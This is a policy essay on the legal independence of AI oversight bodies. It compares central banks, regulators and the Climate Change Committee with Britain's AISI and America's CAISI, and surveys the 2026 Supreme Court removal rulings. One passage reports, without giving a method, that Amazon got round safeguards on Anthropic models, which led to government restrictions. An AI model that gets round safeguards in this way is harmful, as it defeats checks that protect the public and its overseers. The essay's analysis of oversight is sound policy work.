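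The difference between the medium and strong groups held up in most of Acemoglu and colleagues' tests, but the difference between the medium and weak groups often did not. The data therefore support the claim about well-governed countries better than the claim about badly governed ones. The researchers also stress that their findings are correlations. Several countries reformed their central bank as part of a larger package against inflation, and in Chile, Bolivia and Greece inflation had started to fall before the law changed.

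Politicians in the medium group may also have used government spending to get what they wanted, since it tended to rise as a share of the economy after reform. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a seesaw effect. In the 1970s the Colombian president Misael Pastrana, needing support after a disputed election, could direct the central bank to give firms easy credit. In the 1990s Ernesto Samper needed support after a scandal over drug money, but by then the bank was independent, so he raised public sector wages and military spending instead. The statistical evidence for the seesaw is weaker than the evidence on inflation. Still, ministers who could no longer give an AI institute orders might set up a second, friendlier body and take its advice instead.

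Britain had low inflation before the Bank of England became independent, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite it to explain why reform has little visible effect in such countries. British governments had learned to fear inflation before 1997, through decades of elections and painful experience. Voters have not yet punished a government for ignoring a warning about an AI model, so a law on AI oversight may achieve more in these countries than central bank reform did.

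### Who else has to agree to a repeal

A country can restrain its leaders well and still let one party change any law. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, therefore looked at the number of veto players. They argued that giving power to an independent central bank makes a government's promises more believable only if someone else can stop the government from taking the power back. Consistent with this, they found that delegation increased credibility more where there were several veto players, and that politicians in those countries replaced central bank governors less often. Both effects were stronger where the veto players disagreed more with one another.

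Britain does badly on this test, because a government with a firm Commons majority is almost the only veto player. Its record on central banking is still good. In the 1980s the Bank of England's legal independence score was among the lower ones in the industrial world, yet the Bank changed governors once every ten years on average, and the specialists Cukierman and colleagues surveyed rated its independence in practice at 0.64. That rating looks generous, since the Chancellor set interest rates, but the low turnover is a matter of record. British governments respected the governor's term for reasons that had little to do with how hard the law was to repeal.

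By Keefer and Stasavage's reasoning, American law should protect an AI body better than British law would, because more veto players have to agree to a repeal. Hostility between the parties should strengthen that protection, but it also makes the law hard to pass. The reasoning applies only to changes that need a new law. If the courts let a president dismiss the head of an agency without Congress's agreement, divisions in Congress no longer protect the agency head.

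Veto players can also keep the protected body from getting help it needs. Deborah Mabbett, a professor of public policy, and her co-author studied central banks in the financial crisis, when the banks needed governments to act with them. The veto players who had protected the banks from interference could also block that cooperation. An AI institute that discovered an urgent danger in a released model might face the same problem, since it would need ministers or legislators to act within days.

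### Regulators: does the law set them free?

Regulators of energy, telecoms or medicines are closer to an AI oversight body than central banks are, because they make many separate decisions about companies and have no single target. They are also easier for politicians to pressure. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, report that national politicians in Europe gave independent regulators significant powers over markets and then politicised them. Gilardi (2007) compared the legal independence of central banks and regulators in Western Europe and found a pattern that existing explanations could not account for, which is another reason to be careful about applying lessons from one to the other.

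In *De facto independence after delegation*, the political scientist Martino Maggetti (2007) tested whether regulators with strong legal protection are independent in fact. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a degree of membership in a group such as "legally independent" and then tests whether one condition always accompanies another. He judged independence from politicians by signs including how often officials move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, how far politicians influence the agency's budget and internal organisation, and whether appointments are partisan (listed in Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010, *The independence of regulatory authorities*).

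He concluded that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The 16 European regulators he compared include clear exceptions in both directions, two of them in Sweden. The Swedish competition authority was more independent in practice than on paper, while the financial regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice. Both agencies worked under the same constitution and political parties, so a national habit of obeying the law can't explain the difference.

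Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop disagreed in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They compared a larger and more varied group of agencies, judging actual independence by the turnover of agency heads, and found that those with more legal protection tended to be more independent.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet it raises the risk. Similarly, two or three exceptions disprove the claim that legal protection always works, but it could still usually help. Maggetti studied 16 agencies, probably too few to settle that question. Gilardi and Maggetti report that a one-point rise in the legal score was associated with a rise of 0.37 in the score for actual independence, with a standard error of 0.43. That estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with either no relationship or a rise of a full point.

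The measures also differ in a way that favours each side's conclusion. A statute most directly controls terms of office and rules on dismissal, so a researcher who counts departures is looking where the law is most likely to have had an effect. Maggetti's indicators include private contacts and influence over budgets, which a statute controls less easily. Hanretty and Koop's own definition of political independence, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, requires that an agency decide without interference from politicians and without considering what they would prefer. Turnover can reveal some of that interference, but it misses an agency head who keeps her job by guessing what the minister wants.

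A statute would probably make the heads of AISI and CAISI more likely to serve out their terms, but it is much less certain that it would change what those bodies write in their reports. Gilardi and Maggetti note that regulators with high independence in practice were often older, or combined strong legal protection with a political system that had several veto players. AISI is new, and Britain has few veto players.

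### Turkey: how a law with a fixed term came apart

Governments have weakened central banks in many ways. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (Bodea, 2022) describes politicisation and reversals of differing severity in that region. Turkey's government kept the central bank and the bank's duty to pursue stable prices, but removed what made the governor hard to dismiss.

After a financial crisis in 2001, Turkey rewrote its central bank law to make price stability the bank's main objective and let it choose its own instruments. The governor had a five-year term, and ministers could remove him early only on narrow grounds, such as taking a forbidden outside post or becoming unable to do the job. Acemoglu and colleagues show that inflation fell steeply around the time of reform in Turkey and some other countries in their medium group. On the evidence available in 2008, the reform was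 a success.

In April 2017 Turkish voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that abolished the post of prime minister and put the executive under the president. In May 2018 parliament authorised the government to bring existing laws into line by decree. In July, just as the new system began, the government used this power to remove the governor's five-year term from the central bank law, as one item in a very long list of technical amendments. A presidential decree published the next day let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint and dismiss senior officials, including the governor, by his own decision. The government did not have to win a vote in parliament on whether the central bank should be independent.

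Erdoğan first used the power a year later, in July 2019, when he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24%. Erdoğan believed, against the view of nearly all economists, that high interest rates cause inflation. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the rate to 8.25% within a year. Erdoğan dismissed him in November 2020 after the currency fell sharply. Naci Ağbal then raised the rate to 19%, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. Under Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, the bank cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year.

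Turkey's official annual inflation was about 16% when Ağbal left. It reached 36% in December 2021 and 85.5% in October 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices for every importing country, which caused some of the increase. But euro area inflation peaked at 10.6% in the same month, so energy can account for only part of Turkey's inflation. The fall of the lira, which followed the rate cuts, probably accounts for much of the rest.

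After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new finance minister and another governor, and the bank raised its rate from 8.5% to 50% by March 2024. Inflation had fallen to about 44% by the end of 2024. The bank's policy changed because the president had changed his mind, as one would expect of a bank that had lost its independence. Between 2019 and 2024 Turkey changed governors five times, or 0.83 times a year, twice its rate in the decades that Cukierman and colleagues studied.

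Their legal index would barely have changed, since losing both the fixed term and the protection against dismissal takes less than 0.07 off a bank's score. In June 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the provisions that gave the president power over the governor's term, ruling that a decree could not settle such matters. The ruling came almost five years after the first dismissal, and the court delayed its effect for a year.

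Keefer and Stasavage's account explains the Turkish case fairly well. The statute held as long as changing it required agreement from people who might refuse, and it gave way once one leader controlled the presidency, the party and the parliamentary majority. Drafters therefore can't rely on the veto players who exist when they write the law, since a country's score for political constraints in 2004 poorly predicted what its law would withstand in 2019.

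### The Climate Change Committee: a consensus that ended before the law did

A milder test is still under way in Britain. It involves the Climate Change Committee, which resembles an AI institute more closely than a central bank does. The committee is a small group of experts that advises the government on limits for greenhouse gas emissions and reports to Parliament every year on whether ministers are meeting them. It has no power over companies. Ministers may reject its advice on the limits, but they must give reasons, and they must respond to its annual reports.

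The Climate Change Act created the committee in 2008. The Conservatives, then in opposition, had campaigned for such a law, and the Commons passed the bill 463 to 3 at its final vote. Probably few British public bodies have begun with more political consensus. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the Act's target to net zero emissions by 2050.

On 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised that her party would repeal the Act if it won the next election. Theresa May, who had introduced the net zero target as prime minister, called this a catastrophic mistake. The party had lost voters to Reform UK, which opposes net zero. Supporting net zero had once helped the Conservatives look modern, but it now put off voters they wanted to win back.

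The Act remains in force because the Conservatives are in opposition and the next general election need not take place until August 2029. The committee still has its duties and ministers still have to answer it, even though the political agreement that produced it has gone. If the committee had rested on that agreement alone, a new government could have abolished it without a debate in Parliament. The Act also created duties that outsiders can enforce in court. In May 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting its emission limits was unlawful, in a case campaigners could bring only because the Act required a plan.

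The Act did less to protect the committee from neglect. When the chair, Lord Deben, left in June 2023, ministers let an interim chair fill the post for about two years. This was legal because the Act says who appoints the chair but sets no deadline. The vacancy does not seem to have silenced the committee, which kept publishing critical reports throughout. A less confident body might have waited for a permanent chair before criticising the government.

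The seventeen years between the Act and the promise to repeal it are weak evidence that the statute restrained anyone. For most of that time both main parties wanted the committee to exist, so the law was not tested. It would be tested if a party committed to repeal won a majority. By convention, the House of Lords does not block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, so it would probably not prevent the repeal. The committee exists only under the Act, so a government could abolish it by repealing the Act without replacing it, and would not have to dismiss any members.

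## How have the American and British AI institutes fared without legal protection?

A government could close Britain's AISI or America's CAISI without repealing an act, which it could not do with the Climate Change Committee. Both institutes have still outlived the governments that created them. Since April 2026, however, CAISI has lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of models, while AISI has gained funding and advised the Prime Minister directly.

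### CAISI under two presidents

The Commerce Department created the American AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI but kept the institute. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name and gave it a new mission. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Even so, the staff went on testing frontier models much as they had under Biden.

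In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, and dropped him within days. A Commerce official confirmed to the Daily Signal, the conservative news site that Mitchell writes for, that the department had changed its mind. Reports differ on who made the decision. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, but Mitchell's unnamed sources said that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

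The official gave no reason. Press reports blamed Burns's time at Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

According to an unnamed Commerce official in the October report that CNA relayed, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre at about this time: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If this is right, the White House had a share in running CAISI six months before anyone reported a plan to move the centre's senior staff to the White House.

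On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what the underlying model could do. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements. Transformer, which reported the deletion, found no explanation for it. The agreements seem to have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that testing was going on as before.

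On 2 June Trump ordered federal agencies to ask leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release. That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer reported the halt, and the Associated Press found in November that it was still in force. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

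The Standing's anonymous news tracker, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), names Cairncross among the officials who gave the order and links the halt to a new system of classified testing under the security agencies. It also says CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, but CAISI had claimed only to have completed that many, so the tracker's account of who gave the order needs better support.

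### Who restricted Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The events of June and July tested whether the American government would use its own experts for an urgent decision. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who has no responsibility for testing AI.

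On 12 June Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Amodei read the letter and realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline altogether. He called back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the aim. The controls are on record, but the details of the calls come from an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

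CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer concludes that these tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest between people with influence over the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, who had already left his post as the president's AI adviser. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, with Lutnick at the G7 summit discussing which countries should get access to advanced models while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

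The centre had more say over when the restrictions ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the changes inadequate, according to the official who spoke to Axios. The company made further fixes, and the models returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this. In a statement quoted in Mitchell's *SCOOP*, the company said that CAISI's researchers had "tested both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's staff may have thought the safeguards strong and still wanted them stronger. They could have cleared up the discrepancy by publishing their assessment, but the administration had stopped them from doing so.

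In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, this time without a formal order. In early July it was still holding daily technical talks about a wider release, and it made significant changes before the government was satisfied. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic both thought the government had overreacted. There is less published detail about who decided on GPT-5.6 than about who acted against Anthropic, but Transformer reports that CAISI had a peripheral role in both decisions.

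Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who said he was not giving OpenAI's view, described the result in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* as a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it. He also passed on reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies. Transformer's two sources said instead that testing was uninterrupted, and neither account has been officially confirmed. Under either account, the companies had to guess at a standard that a testing institute was well placed to write.

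Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after he took over. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), but the administration did not explain it. That month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across government, and left CAISI off the list of participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

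### AISI under two parties

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI, and Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024. The new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute within months of taking office, as Lutnick did in America. Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Four months later, Lutnick also removed "Safety" from the American centre's name.

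Kyle also changed the institute's remit. In the written statement that followed, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the institute would work on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. He created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and brought in the defence ministry's laboratory as a partner, and none of these changes required a vote.

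Ministers presented the change as one of emphasis. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute lost little under the new remit. But a chair whom the minister can dismiss at will would probably have said the same if it had lost a great deal.

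On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to develop uses of AI that would help the economy. AISI tests Anthropic's models and belongs to the department that announced the deal. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, responded to the change by calling for safety evaluation that is "insulated from industry partnerships".

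The British institute has grown into the best-funded body of its kind. A column in Mint puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join. The extra £120 million that ministers announced in October 2026 equals roughly fifteen years of CAISI's regular budget.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, told reporters that many other countries now wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

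AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which left it exposed in September when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that two anonymous sources described the request to Politico. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. In a published letter, AISI acknowledged only that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

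AISI's leaders also have close ties to the government. Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Like CAISI, AISI has had temporary leadership, but the British government chose someone its security agencies already knew.

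### Why one kept its influence

Political consensus explains why both institutes survived a change of government, but it does little to explain why they later fared differently. Trump's administration kept CAISI in 2025 and sidelined it in 2026, with no election in between. Congress had not turned against the centre, and a Republican and a Democrat in the House jointly drafted the bill that would give it $100 million. Agreement in the legislature did not protect it, because the president's staff could quickly remove a director or stop a report.

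Money accounts for part of the difference, because it lets AISI test more models for longer and compete harder for staff. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it has somewhat less than twice as much to spend per employee. Funding is also partly a result of influence, since ministers pay for advice they want. A larger budget for CAISI would not have stopped the White House from choosing a different director or included Fall when Lutnick and Bessent made decisions.

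CAISI's staff are not obviously weaker than AISI's. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and according to Transformer, the centre's technical staff are among the strongest in Washington. But AISI has more public results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's contribution, because it does some of its testing in classified settings.

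The institutes' usefulness to politicians better explains how they have fared. Britain has no major AI developer, and AISI gives its ministers something to offer in talks with the countries that do and with the developers themselves. Kendall called the institute "globally influential" in the speech announcing her plan to win Britain more leverage, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. An American president already has leverage, because he can have the Commerce Secretary telephone a chief executive and get a model taken offline the same night.

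CAISI also has rivals that AISI lacks. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that when the White House began planning reviews of new models in May 2026, one option put the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence in charge. Industry sources were already describing CAISI as sidelined. Cairncross and Bessent were then fighting over who should lead on AI, which left little say for the director of a small centre inside a third department. Britain's cyber security agency, by contrast, works with AISI as a partner.

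The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, however. It looks sidelined because the American government made big decisions about models without relying on it. The British government has made no comparable decision, such as restricting Fable or delaying GPT-5.6, so it has had no occasion to bypass AISI. If British ministers gained the power to block a release, the Treasury and the security agencies would want a say too, and AISI's advice to the Prime Minister might count for less than it does now.

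Two institutes are too few to separate these causes with confidence. CAISI was also unlucky, since its new director came from the one large AI company the administration was fighting. But usefulness fits the timing best. American officials began to take frontier AI seriously after Mythos appeared in April 2026, and they then wanted control over the testing. British ministers facing the same model had a reason to advertise their testers' work.

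### Is AISI independent or only in favour?

No public evidence shows AISI resisting its ministers, or ministers trying to suppress its findings. This could mean that ministers respect the institute's judgement, or that the two sides have not yet disagreed about anything important.

AISI and the British government have had few occasions to disagree. Most of AISI's findings concern American products, so a bad result embarrasses an American company and makes the British institute look competent. The government would find it harder to accept a serious fault in a model that a British department had just bought, or in one whose developer was about to announce a large investment in Britain. In the United States, nearly every important finding creates this kind of conflict, because the president wants American companies to win.

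The best evidence in AISI's favour is its directors' letter warning the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about growing risks, even though his government wants economic growth from AI. So they are willing to give him unwelcome news in private. The letter doesn't show that they could publish such news against his wishes, because he asked them to publish this letter.

The dispute over access in September gave AISI a further reason to avoid embarrassing ministers, because it relies on them to negotiate its access to models. Narayan said that the government had worked for weeks with the developers and the US government to keep that access, including at the King's meeting with AI companies in Scotland and at the United Nations. AISI's employees also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so the public would probably not hear about any disagreement.

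On this record, AISI has the government's support. It may also be independent, but its independence has not been tested. That support has at least lasted through several changes of minister. Kyle and Kendall each served as technology secretary, and Burnham is the second Labour prime minister the institute has worked under.

### Would a statute have prevented what happened to CAISI?

Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2024 that set CAISI's name, duties and place in the Commerce Department, protected its director from dismissal without cause, and required it to publish its findings. The law would have affected some events much more than others.

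A law would have kept the word "safety" in the centre's name but changed little of its work. Lutnick could not have changed a statutory name by announcement, as he did in June 2025. Trump's later "super intelligence" order would probably not have changed it either, because the order covers only non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A law could also have listed the dangers that the centre must test for, but Lutnick kept the main ones in the new mission anyway, and he could still have told staff which to put first.

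**The removal of Burns, April 2026.** For-cause protection covers people who hold an office. If Burns was still joining, as Mitchell's sources said, it would not yet have applied to him. If he had been in the job for four days, he could have sued, but a court would have needed months to rule, and the Supreme Court's decisions that June might have defeated his case. A law requiring the Senate to confirm the director would have made more difference. The White House would have had to choose the nominee itself, and would presumably have noticed that Burns came from Anthropic and chosen someone else.

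A duty to keep a public list of testing agreements would have made the May 2026 deletion of the web pages unlawful. The deletion was the least harmful of these events, because the text of CAISI's announcement remained available through a press release service and the testing seems to have carried on.

A statute would probably have made the most difference to the halt in publication in June 2026. If the law had set a deadline for publication, officials who wanted to hold back a report would have had to miss it openly or find a legal exception. They could have cited secrecy, because Trump's order moved much of the testing into a classified setting, and a duty to publish would hardly have covered secrets. But they would have struggled to use that exception for every report. CAISI had earlier published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that it could describe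 a model's abilities without giving attackers much help. A law could have required at least a public summary of each assessment.

Political pressure might still achieve the same result without a law. Members of Congress began to ask in August why the reports had stopped. Democrats take over the majority in January, and Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has called on the new Congress to set those standards. A committee chair can summon officials and demand documents. But by January the administration will have been silent for at least seven months, a period that included the most disputed decisions of the year.

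Legal independence for CAISI would not have changed the government's decisions to restrict Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. Lutnick used export control powers that the government holds under other laws, and he could still have ignored testers he had no power to dismiss. The law would also have had to require the Commerce Secretary to obtain CAISI's assessment before restricting a model and to explain any departure from it. In Anthropic's case, that might have raised the question of whether other companies' models had the same weakness. It would have done less in OpenAI's case, because the government only made a request, and it can easily avoid a duty that applies to formal orders by not issuing one.

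Fall resigned as director in July 2026. No law could have made him stay. A fixed term might have encouraged him to wait out a bad summer, but it is hard to say more without knowing why he left. A limit on how long an acting director can serve would have put pressure on the administration to fill the vacancy, which was still open almost four months later.

**The move towards the White House, October and November 2026.** A statute that made the director answer to the Commerce Secretary alone would have been a legal obstacle to the plan for three senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The White House could have tried to get round it by borrowing the officials on temporary assignment, and no statute could have stopped it from asking for informal reports, as it reportedly did. A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that poor coordination with the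 Commerce Department had kept CAISI too far from decision-makers. That was a fair description of the problem after the summer of 2026, and a statute designed only to keep the White House out would have made it worse.

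## Can the United States still create an independent AI regulator by law?

A law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal would now face an obstacle that did not exist in 2024. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason, and its reasoning covers most federal regulators. On the same day it kept a governor of the Federal Reserve in office after President Trump tried to dismiss her. Congress can still fix most other parts of independence by law, and several proposals use them to try to restore some protection.

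### Slaughter: regulators answer to the president

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these failings, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

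She could rely on Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), in which the Court upheld the same clause after President Roosevelt fired a conservative FTC commissioner. The justices reasoned that the FTC used no executive power, because its work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Congress went on to create dozens of independent agencies, but later justices found the reasoning hard to defend. By 1988 the Court had conceded that the FTC's powers were executive, at least to some degree.

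In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that no president can carry out every law alone, so he needs officials to act for him. Those officials use the president's power, and he can be responsible for what they do only if he can remove them. Voters can then judge the president because, Roberts wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

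Roberts also denied that protection from dismissal frees an agency from politics. Quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who later became a justice and dissented in this case, he argued that an agency with no need to fear the president tends to obey Congress instead. He has a point, since Congress controls budgets and can summon officials to hearings. But 535 legislators from two parties find it harder to act together to put pressure on an agency than one president does acting alone.

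The ruling applies well beyond the FTC. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. His examples from the FTC's work were writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing them in federal court. An AI regulator that could set binding safety rules or fine developers would have the same kind of power.

If Congress protected such a regulator from dismissal anyway, it might strengthen the president. When the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes that clause and leaves the rest of the law standing. The regulator would lose its protection but keep its powers, which the president would then control. Congress could provide that the powers lapse along with the protection, but then a president who wanted no AI regulation could end it by dismissing the regulator and winning the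 lawsuit.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had settled the question together, and that the usual protections work only in combination. A law can reserve seats for the opposition party, but a president who may dismiss commissioners at will can empty those seats. He can also cut short their long terms and, with enough dismissals, reduce a commission to its chair. Her example was the FTC itself, which had lost all its Democrats.

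Sotomayor answered the accountability argument partly by saying that elected politicians should decide whether presidents control agencies directly, and should answer for the result, because nobody knows for certain whether such control will make agencies more responsive or more oppressive. Voters had elected the Congresses that passed these laws and the presidents who signed them. Her argument is weaker when the current president never agreed to the arrangement, because he may lack the votes to repeal a law his predecessors accepted.

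Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress gave the independent agencies power to make rules, judge disputes and enforce the law, and he doubted that it would have given them so much power if it had expected presidents to control them. A president can now combine those powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution for a crime that a third had created.

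His remedy is for courts to stop Congress from delegating lawmaking in vague terms. This could cause trouble for an AI regulator, because a mandate broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers may also be too vague for him. No other justice joined his opinion, so it is a risk for drafters to consider rather than a binding rule.

### Cook: the exception for the central bank

In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. President Trump demanded her resignation and dismissed her within days. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

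The Court decided the case on a narrow ground. The Federal Reserve Act entitles a governor to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and a social media post provided neither. Trump may try again with a proper procedure. But Roberts, writing for the majority here too, made "cause" a demanding standard. Whether a governor's conduct justifies removal depends at least partly on how serious it was and how closely it relates to her duties. Otherwise, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for replacing her with someone more agreeable.

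The government had not disputed that Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in a dissent. The majority responded by citing the history of early national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the directors, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a "suspicion" of political manipulation would damage a national bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition and that Congress may therefore protect its governors.

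If Congress gave an AI body authority for only ten or twenty years, a future president could veto its renewal. President Andrew Jackson could not control the Second Bank of the United States, but in 1832 he vetoed the bill to renew its charter.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh added a practical reason for the exception, writing that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. An AI regulator could not make that argument today because no comparable market depends on such a regulator.

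Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The three dissenters in Slaughter supplied the other votes for Cook. If a future AI regulator claimed its own exception, those three would probably be sympathetic, but it would also have to persuade both Roberts and Kavanaugh, because the other four justices seem less likely to agree. Thomas even declined to join the part of the Slaughter opinion that leaves room for exceptions.

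### A new technology has no old tradition

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes Cook as the only exception so far to the rule in Slaughter. It also suggests that judges may look for founding-era institutions that resemble the agency before them. An AI regulator would have difficulty passing that test. The nearest thing to an early government testing body may be the Mint Board of 1792, which checked the quality of the new coinage and included the Chief Justice. But Roberts concluded in Slaughter that the president could have removed any member from that work, so the precedent supports the president's removal power.

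More recent practice doesn't count for much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the obvious model for a body that oversees a dangerous technology, and Sotomayor named it among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Roberts replied that Congress can't acquire a power by using it often. He pointed to the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Congress had enacted nearly 300 legislative veto provisions over fifty years when the Court struck the device down in 1983.

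Congress also could not simply assign AI oversight to the Federal Reserve so that the Fed's legal protection would cover it. A footnote in Cook warns that the U.S. Supreme Court was not approving any new regulatory powers for the Fed that have little to do with monetary policy. Congress might still ask the Fed to study how AI affects banks and payments, but testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would be far outside its traditional role.

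### What Congress can still put into law

The table sorts the parts of independence by how well a federal statute could now secure them.

| Part of independence | Can a statute secure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, name and duties | Yes | The president chooses who carries out the duties |
| Funding, including a levy on developers | Yes | A later Congress can change it |
| Senate approval of the head | Yes | The president can leave the post empty |
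| Deadlines for publishing findings | Probably | Officials can claim that findings are secret |
| Review of decisions by a court | Yes | Somebody has to bring a case |
| Quorums, and votes that need both parties | Probably | They can stop the body from acting at all |
| Protection from dismissal for a head who regulates companies | Probably not | The ruling in Slaughter |
| Protection for a lower official appointed by a department head | Unsettled | Slaughter's logic may extend to these officials |
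| Protection for a body that only investigates and informs Congress | Probably | It can't enforce anything |

Publication deadlines set by law keep much of their value even if the president can dismiss the regulator's head. The president can remove a director who is about to publish an awkward report, but the next director faces the same deadline, so the president has to keep finding people willing to miss it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

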